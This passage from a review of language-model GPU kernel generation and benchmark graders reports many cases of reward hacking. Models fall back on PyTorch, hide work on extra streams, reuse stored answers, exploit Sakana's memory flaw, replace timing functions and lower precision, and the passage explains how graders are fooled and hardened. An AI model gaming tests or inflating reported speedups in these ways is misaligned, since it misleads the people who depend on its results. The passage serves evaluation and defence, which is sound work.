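Training also taught models to cheat. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Baronio and colleagues often found kernels that just called the original PyTorch code. Some wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch if the kernel failed. A model that rarely writes a working kernel gets most of its reward from such answers, so training reinforces them. QwQ-32B was better at the task, but on Level 2 it sometimes fused only easy operations such as ReLU and left the convolution to PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own functions for the calculation. *daVinci-kernel*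 (2026) describes similar "lazy optimization", and its reward depends partly on the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels.

In CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek V3 in three stages. They first fine-tuned it on 2,105 correct kernels that six language models had written for the KernelBench tasks. V3 then repeatedly wrote new kernels and trained on the correct ones. The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which each prompt contained earlier kernels and their speedups, as in evolutionary search. V3 had to explain why some were faster before it wrote its own.

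A GPU can run several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench timed only the main stream. During training, V3 learned to put work on other streams, so the timer stopped before the work was done. Li and colleagues found this in 82 of 250 kernels, and it produced a false overall speedup of 18x. An earlier version of their paper had reported an average speedup of 17.7x. Other kernels shrank the task or returned results stored from an earlier run. METR had found the same timing problem and discarded 17 kernels that used extra streams.

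With the timer repaired, CUDA-L1 had a mean speedup of 3.12 on an A100, the generation of GPU before the H100. A few very large speedups, up to 120, pulled up the mean, and the median was 1.42. Evolutionary search with the untrained V3 had given a mean of 1.32 and a median of 1.03, so training helped. But Li and colleagues built the training data from the same 250 tasks they used for the test. Their result shows how far training can improve kernels for known tasks, but it is weaker evidence about new tasks than Kevin's. Zhang and colleagues also report that CUDA-L1 often returned standard PyTorch operations instead of optimising a CUDA kernel.

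Training has since moved to stronger models. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve GPT-5's Triton code, and removed training examples that resembled KernelBench tasks. With one attempt per task, correct kernels rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that beat torch.compile rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. The trained model's kernels averaged 0.81 times the compiler's speed. Inside a full agent, the same model beat torch.compile on 72.9% of tasks and averaged 2.12 times its speed. Training mainly made the first attempt more reliable, and most of the speed came from the agent's further work.

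### Guiding an agent with the roofline bound

A profiler can show what slows down the current kernel, but not how much faster the task could run with a different design. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) gave agents that information by calculating the roofline bound for each task. They tested this on 59 KernelBench tasks that matter for language models, with 40 attempts per task on an H100.

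The agent profiles its best kernel and divides the running time by the bound to get a gap, g. It proposes several changes, ranks them, tries the best ones and writes down what it learned for later tasks. To rank the changes, it divides each one's expected speedup by scores for the risk that it won't work or won't help. When g is above 5, the formula first raises the expected speedup to the power 1 + log₁₀(g/5). At a gap of 50 the power is 2, so an expected speedup of 4 counts as 16 and one of 1.5 counts as 2.25. The agent therefore tries ambitious redesigns when a kernel is far from the bound and small, safe changes when it is close.

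Hari and colleagues also gave the agents a compact language, µCUTLASS. A model can write 10 to 20 lines specifying choices such as the tile size, number format and operations to fuse, and a compiler turns them into a kernel built from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library. The compiler rejects many invalid combinations before the agent runs them. The table gives average speedups over PyTorch after the team removed kernels that cheated or only called PyTorch's own operations.

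| Model | Plain agent | With µCUTLASS | With µCUTLASS and the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.40 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.69 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04 | 2.85 | 2.79 |

The language helped every model, and the weakest one most. Adding the bound helped the two weaker models but not GPT-5.2, which may have planned well enough without it. GPT-5 with both aids slightly outperformed the GPT-5.2 agent with neither.

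The bound was also useful for deciding when to stop. Hari and colleagues replayed their logs with a rule that ended work on a task once the kernel beat PyTorch and either came close enough to the bound or stopped improving. With settings chosen for each agent, the rule would have saved 19 to 43% of the tokens, the units of text that users pay for, while keeping at least 95% of the average speedup.

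Guidance also seemed to reduce cheating. When a separate program led the agent through the guided steps, reviewers' software rejected 3 to 35 attempts per setup, compared with 306 for GPT-5.2 with µCUTLASS and no guidance. Counting those 306 attempts would have raised that setup's average speedup from 2.85 to 5.34. Once an agent had found a shortcut, it tended to keep using it in later attempts.

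Elaborate scaffolds may matter less as models improve. When Hari and colleagues removed single steps from the guided process, GPT-5-mini without µCUTLASS got worse each time, while GPT-5.2 did about as well as before. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a general coding agent running Claude Fable 5.1 only a target speed and a few rules, and left it to write its own tests and timing code. On kernels for a single input size, a specialised scaffold with the same model reached 0.95 times the performance of this simpler setup. The scaffold still helped when one solution had to cover many input sizes. But Chen and colleagues had to rebuild the scaffold from incomplete public material, and their copy produced slower kernels than those the scaffold's makers had released, so the original may help more than their comparison suggests.

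## What went wrong with the Sakana AI CUDA Engineer?

Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up with NVIDIA among its investors, announced its AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. The system uses language models to turn PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then searches for faster versions. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quotes the company's claim that its kernels for common machine learning operations reached 10 to 100 times the speed of PyTorch. The project page, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), lists a few higher speedups, including 381-fold for instance normalization, which rescales each channel of an image, and 147-fold for multiplying two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

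Sakana also released the kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run them. Within a day, X users had re-timed some of them and found that one kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150x was about three times slower than PyTorch. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who blamed a subtle error in Sakana's code.

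Sakana soon acknowledged the fault. In a statement, most of which is reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company wrote that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. It apologised and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, then gave a much lower estimate. He expected gains of 10% to 100%, or speedups between 1.1× and 2×, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

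TechCrunch described the original claim as being about faster training. Lange and colleagues had tested only the forward pass, so even correct results would have been weak evidence of faster training.

### How the system searched for kernels

The system works in four stages. First, a language model rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes the network's weights as inputs, which makes it easier to translate. Second, a model translates the function into CUDA. If the kernel doesn't compile or gives a wrong output, the system summarises the error and the model tries again, up to ten times. Lange and colleagues got a working translation for 229 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, counting the best result from any of six models.

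The third stage is an evolutionary search that generates four kernels in each of ten rounds per task. The prompt includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest. In some rounds, the system groups earlier kernels with similar code, takes the fastest from each group and asks a model to combine their ideas. The fourth stage finds other tasks with similar PyTorch code and adds their kernels to the prompt. This produced translations for 6 of 15 tasks that had failed before.

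All of this depends on the grader. A wrong kernel that passes the test and appears very fast becomes the best example in later prompts and a likely parent for new kernels. It can also enter the archive and influence other tasks.

### How a kernel could pass without doing the work

Sakana's statement gave few details about the exploit, but Halfacree reports that the system had cheated by reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run. This is possible because of the way PyTorch manages GPU memory. Requesting new memory from the driver is slow, so PyTorch keeps blocks that a program no longer needs and hands them out again without erasing them. The flaw probably worked like this:

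1. The grader runs the original PyTorch code, which writes the correct answer to GPU memory.
2. PyTorch marks a block containing that answer as free, but the numbers stay in it.
3. The new code asks for an array of the same size to hold its output, and PyTorch gives it the old block.
4. The new kernel has a bug and writes only part of its output, or none of it.
5. The grader compares the block with the expected output, finds the old correct numbers and passes the kernel.
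6. The timer measures a kernel that did very little work, so the speedup looks enormous.

The grader has to keep one copy of the correct answer for the comparison, so the leftover must be a second copy. In the triangular multiplication, that copy could be a temporary result. The PyTorch code multiplies two lower triangular matrices and then sets everything above the diagonal of the product to zero. The product already has zeros there, so it is identical to the final answer. PyTorch frees this temporary product and can give its block of memory to the new kernel.

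The grader could have exposed the flaw by running the new kernel before the original code, or by filling the free memory with wrong numbers. Testing on more random inputs would not have helped, because each run of the original code leaves the correct answer for that input in memory.

### Checking the speedups against the hardware

Even without reading the code, anyone could have found reason to doubt the claimed speedup by comparing it with the roofline bound, the shortest running time the hardware allows. Memory bandwidth sets this bound for instance normalization, as it does for ReLU. A 381-fold speedup would be possible only if PyTorch's own version took at least 381 times as long as the bound. PyTorch would then be using less than 0.3% of the memory bandwidth, which is hard to believe of a standard library operation.

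The triangular multiplication uses 4096 by 4096 matrices of 32-bit numbers, which take 67 MB each. A perfect kernel that reads only the lower halves of the two inputs and writes the full output would move 134 MB, which takes 0.040 ms at the H100's 3.35 TB/s. Skipping all multiplications by zero leaves about 4096³/3 operations, or 23 billion, which would still take 0.023 ms in 16 bits on the tensor cores. Moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, so the lower bound on the runtime is 0.040 ms.

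A speedup of 147 would require PyTorch to take at least 147 × 0.040 ms, or 5.9 ms. PyTorch does the full multiplication, zeros included, which takes 2.05 ms at the peak rate of the H100's general-purpose units. Even with a perfect new kernel, the claimed speedup is possible only if PyTorch runs at about a third of that peak or less. If PyTorch runs at the peak rate, the largest possible speedup is about 51.

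Hari and colleagues use such a check on their own agents' kernels. Their software flags any running time more than 10% below the bound for 16-bit arithmetic. On their 59 KernelBench tasks, kernels that exactly reached the bound would average a speedup of 7.46 over PyTorch. Some tasks allow much larger speedups, but routine speedups of 10 to 100 are inconsistent with that average. The check takes little compute, but it rarely flagged a kernel in their experiments because most cheating kernels were not fast enough to beat the bound. It would have flagged Sakana's largest reported speedups but missed many smaller false ones.

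### What remained in the revised paper

Sakana repaired the grader and published new results. The best speedup for instance normalization fell from 381 to 4.1. For the triangular multiplication, Lange and colleagues now report speedups between 0.4 and 4.4, depending on the search settings. The median over all 250 tasks was 1.34, and 186 kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's eager mode. The project page lists the same median beside the speedups of 381 and 147, so even there the headline speedups were a few extreme cases.

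In the revised paper, Lange and colleagues still advertised speedups of 50x or more for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and for some fused 3D convolutions. They had kept all of KernelBench's tasks, including those METR had removed as faulty. They wrote that they had checked their top kernels for "exploitative/trivial" code.

In September 2025, Sakana's researchers withdrew much of this in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They describe speedups of 50x to 120x on KernelBench as fake and print two of the kernels. The kernel with a 124x speedup was for a task that applies a convolution, averages the result over its channels and takes the softmax of each average. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the kernel writes a constant. Its code still contains the convolution loops, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can remove them.

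The other printed kernel multiplies by a diagonal matrix and has a speedup of 51. "Fake" is too harsh a word for it, since it gives the right answer for any input. As in the first KernelBench results, most of the gain comes from comparing the kernel with inefficient PyTorch code. A third kernel, highlighted in the revised paper with a speedup of 85, was for a task that averages the output of a normalization step. That step removes the average of each group of numbers, so the final result hardly depends on the input.

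The researchers also ran a newer version of their system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. The average speedup was 3.13, and it fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks they considered contaminated. They excluded 19 tasks from Level 1 and about 70 from Level 2, most of them because a language model judged the PyTorch code wasteful. This filter also removes some real improvements, so 1.49 is a conservative estimate.

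### robust-kbench and the gains that survived

The same paper introduces robust-kbench, a benchmark with fewer tasks and stricter tests. The tasks come from a small network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits, the image network ResNet-18 and the language model Llama, plus a layer normalization task. Some test the backward pass, which KernelBench leaves out. A kernel's output must be correct to within 0.00001, compared with 0.01 in KernelBench, for several input sizes, weight initializations and random seeds. The grader averages 2,000 timed runs after 25 warm-up runs and can repeat the measurement with other timing methods.

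Sakana AI added three language-model reviewers to the system to check kernels for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results before they run on the GPU. The reviewers judged 73–82% of test kernels correctly. With their help, the share of valid forward kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. The reviewers save GPU time, but they make too many errors to replace the tests.

The table shows the speedups on an H100.

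| Task | Over eager mode | Over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 12.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama feedforward block | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama RMSNorm | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| ResNet block | 2.49 | 2.59 |
| MNIST convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40 | 5.49 |
| MNIST linear layer | 2.21 | 6.16 |
| MNIST linear layer with ReLU | 2.65 | 5.58 |
| MNIST cross-entropy | 0.91 | 24.87 |
| MNIST linear layer, backward | 1.19 | 1.84 |
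| MNIST linear layer with ReLU, backward | 1.20 | 1.87 |
| MNIST cross-entropy, backward | 0.97 | 1.98 |
| MNIST max pooling, backward | 1.14 | 1.09 |

Eight of the twelve kernels beat both PyTorch's eager mode and torch.compile. The two largest speedups in the table are misleading because each is measured against the slower baseline. The layer normalization kernel is 12.5 times as fast as eager mode, but torch.compile is more than five times as fast as the kernel. The cross-entropy kernel beats torch.compile but is slower than eager mode. Across the twelve kernels, the median speedup over the faster baseline is 1.2.

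Many of the MNIST tasks are also tiny. The backward pass of the linear layer needs about 330,000 operations, which an H100 could do in 5 nanoseconds at its peak rate. A speedup there mostly reflects lower overhead. The Llama feedforward block, which is mostly large matrix multiplications, showed no speedup over eager mode. RMSNorm, a normalization step, did speed up, but it accounts for much less of a language model's arithmetic.

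The researchers also tested some kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. The ResNet kernel kept its advantage, but the layer normalization kernel and the kernel for a linear layer with ReLU lost some of theirs.

### The 2026 review of the kernel archive

Sakana marked 17,481 of the roughly 30,000 kernels in its archive as correct. In March 2026, Hari and colleagues downloaded the archive to compare its kernels with those of their own agents on their 59 tasks. Two tasks had no correct kernel in the archive. For each of the other 57, a language model reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct. If that kernel cheated or only called PyTorch's own operations, the model rejected it and reviewed the next fastest, until it found an acceptable one or ran out of kernels.

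The reviewer examined 450 kernels and accepted 52, each for a different task. It accepted none for five other tasks. The accepted kernels had an average speedup of 1.13x, based on the running times Sakana had reported.

The 398 rejections do not mean that almost 90% of the archive is bad. The review started with the fastest kernels, where false speedups are concentrated, and a task without any acceptable kernel could add many rejections by itself. Kernels that only call PyTorch may be correct, though they aren't evidence of kernel-writing skill. The reviewer may also have made mistakes, and Hari and colleagues did not rerun the kernels. Even so, 1.13 is close to the other corrected figures, and all fall within the range Ha gave in February 2025.

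### The grader, the search and the company's checks

The memory flaw was a fault in the grader, and Lange and colleagues say it affected only a small percentage of cases. The search greatly increased its effect. Suppose one kernel in 200 passes by accident without doing the work. With 40 kernels per task, the chance that at least one does this is 1 − 0.995^40, or 18%. That kernel will usually look like the fastest, so about 45 of the 250 tasks would have a false winner. The real share would probably be higher, because the models are given the apparent winners as examples during the search.

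Sakana's checks should have stopped the largest claims. A 381x speedup on a simple operation needs an explanation, and the company could have compared it with the roofline bound in a few minutes. METR had published its criteria for faulty tasks six days before the announcement. Halfacree mentions that Sakana had discarded some early results because the system reused PyTorch's output. If this happened before the announcement, which is unclear, the company had already seen the same kind of failure.

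Sakana released its kernels, which let others find the error within a day. But Lange and colleagues also suggested using the released archive to train models, which carried a risk, since training on kernels that a faulty grader had wrongly marked as correct could teach a model to write more of them. The correction is uneven because the original announcement's web address now leads to the abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, while the project page still lists the speedups of 381 and 147.

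### Did the models intend to cheat?

Sakana wrote that its system had found a way to "cheat", and called the behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grader without doing the intended work. This description doesn't establish whether a model did so intentionally. Leaving part of a kernel's output unwritten is an ordinary programming error, and models made many errors on these tasks. The search would have kept such a kernel for its apparent speed even if no model knew why it passed. The optimization prompts printed in the September paper describe the operation and the GPU but don't include the grader's code, and without that code a model would have found it harder to plan a memory exploit.

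The softmax kernel is different because the model clearly recognised the shortcut. It wrote in a code comment that the softmax of a single value is always 1. But that constant is the correct answer to the task as written, and the model gave its reason openly. In its account of the memory exploit, Sakana mentions no written reasoning in which the model showed that it knew about the leftover answer and was relying on it, which would be evidence of intent.

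## How can a grader tell that a kernel is correct and fast?

Sakana's memory flaw was one of many ways a grader can go wrong. A grader has to time a kernel and check its output, and a GPU makes both difficult. The CPU carries on while the GPU works, so a timer that doesn't wait for the GPU to finish stops too early. Two correct kernels rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so the grader has to allow some difference, and a wrong kernel's output may fall within it.

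### Timing a kernel

When a PyTorch program launches a kernel, the CPU adds it to the GPU's queue and moves on to the next line of code. If a grader reads the CPU's clock before and after the call, it measures only the launch, which may take a few microseconds even if the kernel runs for several milliseconds. Synchronizing before the second reading corrects this, because it makes the CPU wait until the GPU has finished everything in its queues.

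The result still includes the launch time. Atkins and MacLeod (2023), in *How to Accurately Time CUDA Kernels in Pytorch*, recommend CUDA events, which are markers that the program queues before and after the kernel. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker, and the CPU has to wait only once, at the end. Events are less reliable for very short kernels, because the GPU may reach the first marker before the CPU has queued the kernel, and the measured time then includes the gap. Atkins and MacLeod solve this by making the GPU sleep briefly first, so that the kernel and both markers are already queued when it resumes.

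The first runs of a kernel are usually slower than later ones because the GPU has to load the code, PyTorch has to request memory, and for convolutions PyTorch may try several algorithms to find the fastest. Graders therefore do some untimed warm-up runs first.

Clock speed is another source of error because a GPU changes it with temperature and power use. Locking the clock well below its maximum makes timings more repeatable, although the GPU can still slow down to protect itself. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reports that its own timing loop left the GPU idle between runs, so the clock speed dropped and the researchers wrongly withdrew a real speedup.

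Repeated runs also leave data in the L2 cache. A 2048 by 2048 matrix in BF16 takes 8.4 MB and fits in the H100's 50 MB cache, so from the second run on, a kernel could read it without going to main memory. Graders prevent this by overwriting the cache before each timed run. But the overwriting can make a kernel look slower than it would be in a real model, where the previous kernel has often just written the data and part of it is still in the cache.

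Averaging many runs reduces the variation that remains. This matters especially in a search, because an agent that keeps the fastest of several hundred kernels will tend to pick one whose measured time was low by luck. The same researchers retimed their fastest kernels under cleaner conditions, and three of the claimed speedups did not hold up.

### Why correct kernels give different numbers

Computers round the result of almost every calculation with fractional numbers, so the order of the steps can change the answer. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, and between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a kernel adds 1 to 256, it gets 257, which BF16 rounds to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the kernel adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Most kernels keep their running totals in 32 bits, so their errors are far smaller than this. But a tiled matrix multiplication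 adds its products in a different order from PyTorch's version, so the last digits of the two results will often differ.

Graders therefore accept an output o if it is close enough to the reference value r:

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|

Here atol, the absolute tolerance, is a fixed allowance, and rtol is an allowance proportional to the reference value. KernelBench first set both to 0.01. Its newer grader uses 0.0001 for 32-bit tasks and keeps 0.01 for 16-bit ones.

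No single pair of tolerances works well everywhere. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, tested correct kernels from Liger, an open-source library, and found that PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of the runs. Often the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one calculation, the grader would have failed a kernel that returned 0.00146484, when the true value was about 0.00146491. PyTorch's BF16 reference gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high.

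The size of the rounding error in a correct kernel also depends on the input. RMSNorm divides each row of numbers by their root mean square, which magnifies every rounding error if the numbers are all close to zero. For RMSNorm's backward pass, Shi found that correct kernels needed an atol and rtol of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125 on rows close to zero. A grader that allows 0.125 everywhere will miss many real errors on ordinary inputs.

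Engineers face the same problem when they test kernels written by people. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a library for running language models, allowed errors of 0.5 and missed a bug that made the kernel read from the wrong place in memory.

### When the tolerance is larger than the answer

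A fixed tolerance is an especially weak check when the correct outputs are close to zero. One KernelBench task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row sum to 1, so a typical output is about 1/393,216, or 0.0000025. With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, the grader allows an error about 4,000 times as large as a typical output, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reports that an output of all zeros passes on four of the first 60 Level 1 tasks at the 16-bit tolerance, and on two at the 32-bit tolerance. The researchers also found two wrong softmax kernels among their own results. One applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Its outputs were 384 times too large, but they were still within the tolerance because they were only around 0.001. It had a speedup of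 1.74, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a speedup of 283. The researchers investigated it because such a speedup is impossible for an operation limited by memory bandwidth.

*Case Study* (2026), by the start-up Wafer, describes a similar failure on an AMD GPU, with an apparent 104-fold speedup. The kernel requested 256 bytes more shared memory than the chip allows, but an older version of AMD's software launched it anyway, and it returned garbage after 0.020 ms. The garbage passed the correctness check because the correct outputs were about 0.00006, far below the tolerance of 0.001. The matrix multiplication alone needs 69 billion operations. Doing them in 0.020 ms would require 3.4 quadrillion per second, far above the chip's peak rate for 32-bit arithmetic. Wafer noticed the implausible speed and added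 a check that runs the kernel several times on the same input and requires identical results. The kernel failed this check because its output changed from run to run.

A better fix for small outputs is to measure the error relative to the whole output. The grader divides the square root of the sum of squared errors by the square root of the sum of squared values in the correct output. An output of all zeros then has an error of exactly 1, and the chunked softmax has an error of about 383, both far above the researchers' proposed limit of 0.02. The researchers also check properties that a correct output must have, such as softmax rows that add up to 1.

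A grader can also set the tolerance separately for each operation. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) sets it at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of a correct kernel's errors. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) notes that this raised the share of faulty runs detected from 73% to 82%, but that 20 of 1,882 correct runs then failed, up from none.

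Shi calculates how much rounding error is plausible for each output number on the given input. This method accepted all 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs. On one of the GPUs, it caught 116 of 124 deliberately broken kernels, while fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. The drawback is that someone has to write down every task's calculation with all its rounding steps.

### Other sizes and unusual inputs

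Even with a perfect tolerance, a test misses any bug that its inputs don't trigger. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a softmax kernel that processes each row in blocks of a fixed size and fills the unused places with zeros. Softmax takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Since the exponential of zero is 1, each padding zero adds 1 to that sum. If the row is 0, 0, 0 and the kernel pads it to four places, each output is 1/4 instead of 1/3. A row of 256 numbers needs no padding, so the kernel's output is correct.

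This kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with randomly chosen sizes but none of 10 tests with only regular sizes. Sarkar's grader, which varied the sizes and compared outputs with a 64-bit reference, caught all nine faulty kernels in the first experiment and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar added the bugs deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often language models make such mistakes. *KernelGenBench* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole benchmark, accepting a kernel only if it passes every tested combination of size, number format and memory layout.

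Shah and Shrestha tested 2,638 kernels written by language models, taken from a public collection whose own grader had accepted them. They found that 39.5% failed at least one check that needs no numerical tolerance. Of the 1,043 that failed, 868 returned an ordinary number where PyTorch would have returned infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero). Without the check for this, the failure rate is 8.7%. Whether replacing a NaN is a serious fault depends on the use. In training, a NaN is a sign to engineers that something has gone wrong, and a kernel that hides it can let a damaged run continue.

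They also tested 213 kernels from Sakana's archive but, unlike Hari and colleagues, did not start from the fastest. They found faults in 43, not counting failures caused by using a different number format. Thirty-seven of the faulty kernels worked only for certain input sizes, which KernelBench allows. Only one of the 213 failed the main test of numerical accuracy.

### SOL-ExecBench and its score

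*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that NVIDIA released in March 2026, combines many of these methods. Its 235 problems come from 124 AI models for language, images, audio and video, and they target the B200, a GPU one generation newer than the H100. Of these, 94 have a single operation, 82 have several operations to fuse, 33 use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and 26 come from software that runs language models for users. The backward pass accounts for 46 of the problems. Most problems have 16 sets of input sizes.

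For each set, the grader runs three trials, each with 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, and reports the mean. Before every timed run, it clears the L2 cache by writing zeros to 256 MB of memory and copies the inputs to new addresses. It locks the GPU's clock at 1,500 MHz. To choose tolerances for most problems, Lin and colleagues ran the reference code repeatedly on random inputs, found the smallest absolute tolerance it needed, and added 25%. The grader also rejects an output of all zeros if the correct output is not all zeros.

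The benchmark's score measures how close a kernel comes to the roofline bound. Let T_k be the kernel's running time, T_b the baseline's and T_SOL the bound, which stands for "speed of light". The baseline takes T_b − T_SOL longer than the bound. The fraction of that excess time still left in the new kernel is

g = (T_k − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL)

A kernel that reaches the bound has g = 0, one that only matches the baseline has g = 1, and a slower one has a larger g. The SOL score converts this into a number between 0 and 1:

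S = 1 / (1 + g)

The baseline scores 0.5, a kernel at the bound scores 1, and very slow kernels approach 0. Wrong kernels score 0. The overall result is the average score over all problems.

Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds, the bound is 50 and the new kernel takes 75. Half of the baseline's excess time over the bound remains, so g = 0.5 and the score is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the bound were 10 microseconds, g would be 65/90, or 0.72, and the score would be 0.58. The speedup is 1.33 in both cases, but the kernel has much more room for improvement in the second.

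If a kernel beats the bound, the grader flags it for inspection. The agent may have cheated, but the bound can also be wrong. NVIDIA's software calculates it from the shapes of the arrays, not their values, so it can miss a legitimate shortcut that the data allow.

Lin and colleagues used their own agents to solve the problems. With the PyTorch reference as the baseline, the median score was 0.732, or a g of 0.37, which means the median solution removed 63% of PyTorch's excess time. The team planned to use these solutions as the baseline for later submissions. Against that new baseline, the same solutions would score 0.5, so scores on the public leaderboard can't be compared with 0.732.

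The agents' speedups over PyTorch had almost no correlation with how far their kernels were from the bound (r = 0.10), because a speedup depends heavily on how slow PyTorch was. If PyTorch takes 100 times as long as the bound, a kernel with a speedup of 10 still takes 10 times as long as the bound. If PyTorch takes only 1.5 times as long, a kernel with a speedup of 1.4 nearly reaches it.

Speedup is still informative. Its correlation with the share of excess time removed was 0.81, compared with 0.98 for the SOL score. The 0.98 is close to guaranteed, though Lin and colleagues present it as validation of their score. With PyTorch as the baseline, the share removed is 1 − g and the score is 1/(1 + g), where g is the share of excess time that remains.

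### How submissions mislead a grader

During this work, Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of their agents' submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking. The table groups the main kinds.

| Kind of failure | What misleads the grader | Main defence | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden work | The timer stops while the GPU is still computing | Ban extra streams, count threads, wait for the whole GPU | 100 |
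| Stored answers | Timed runs return a result from an earlier run | Change inputs and memory addresses, repeat the correctness test | 67 |
| Altered timing | The submission replaces the timing functions | Check that these functions are unchanged after the run | 134 |
| Lowered precision | The kernel calculates with fewer bits than the task specifies | Tighten the tolerance | 259 |

The other 29 submissions were rarer forms of hidden work and stored answers.

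CUDA-L1's kernels ran work in extra streams, and the timer missed it because a CUDA event marks the time in only one stream. The grader can count that work by waiting for all streams to finish before it stops the timer.

A kernel can return a stored answer because the timing loop repeats the same task many times. Sakana's reused-memory flaw was similar, except that the grader itself had left the answer in memory. One of NVIDIA's cases involved a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU work that a program can replay with little launch overhead. The kernel ran once during recording, which left the correct output in memory, but the recording was empty, so each timed replay did nothing. This could easily be an ordinary programming mistake. A grader can catch it by erasing the output before a replay and checking it again afterwards.

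Altered timing is harder to explain as a mistake. Python lets a running program replace a library's functions, and the submission runs in the same process as the timer, so it can replace the timing functions. To detect this, the grader records the memory addresses of those functions before running the submission and checks afterwards that they haven't changed.

Lowered precision is the largest and least clear-cut group. Some tasks don't need 32-bit arithmetic, and Lin and colleagues allow a kernel to use fewer bits if its output keeps the required format and meets a tight tolerance. Without this group, the rejection rate would be 8.1%, but it would still not measure deliberate cheating.

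A language model reads the source code of every submission before it runs, to catch what these tests miss. Such reviewers are fast but inconsistent. In *KernelBench-Verified*, two models reviewed 453 kernels that had already passed hidden tests. Together they flagged 48 kernels but agreed on only six, two of which were legitimate.

### Comparing benchmark scores with real training

A kernel can pass all these checks and still be useless in the program it was meant for. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how often this happens. The agents in the study worked on 43 kernel tasks and saw only a proxy score, the speedup of the kernel on its own. The researchers then put each kernel into a whole model and measured training speed, which the agents never saw. They counted a result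 as reward hacking if the proxy improved but training either failed to run or got no faster.

By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel results were reward hacking. The rate was 46.8% on a second set of tasks, where agents wrote programs for problems such as scheduling and packing. The hidden score for those tasks came from a larger set of test cases.

The full paper, an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), gives each model's rate on the kernel tasks: 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The problem grew as the agents took more steps. The share of tasks with a better proxy score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training after ten steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100.

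The label "reward hacking" is too broad here. It fits an agent that makes a kernel look faster by turning off the gradient calculation that training needs. But it also covers a legitimate kernel whose operation takes up so little of the training time that the gain can't be distinguished from noise. The 73.8% is better read as the share of results that looked like progress on the proxy but had no effect on training or harmed it. That share still matters for judging whether kernel scores predict faster training.

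Zhao and colleagues also asked the agents to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. When a review followed each improvement in the proxy score, the rate of reward hacking on kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. When reviews were timed randomly, the rate fell to 61.5% with a 15% probability of review at each step, but it did not fall at 10% or 20%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value should help, so chance may explain part of the effect. On the second set of tasks, reviewing each improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

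Later results on self-improving agents are more encouraging. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote its agents' scaffold and selected versions by their scores on other tasks. Later agents hacked less often than earlier ones on 38 pairs of a kernel and a training setting, even though the system did not select for less hacking.

### What people have to check, and what strict rules cost

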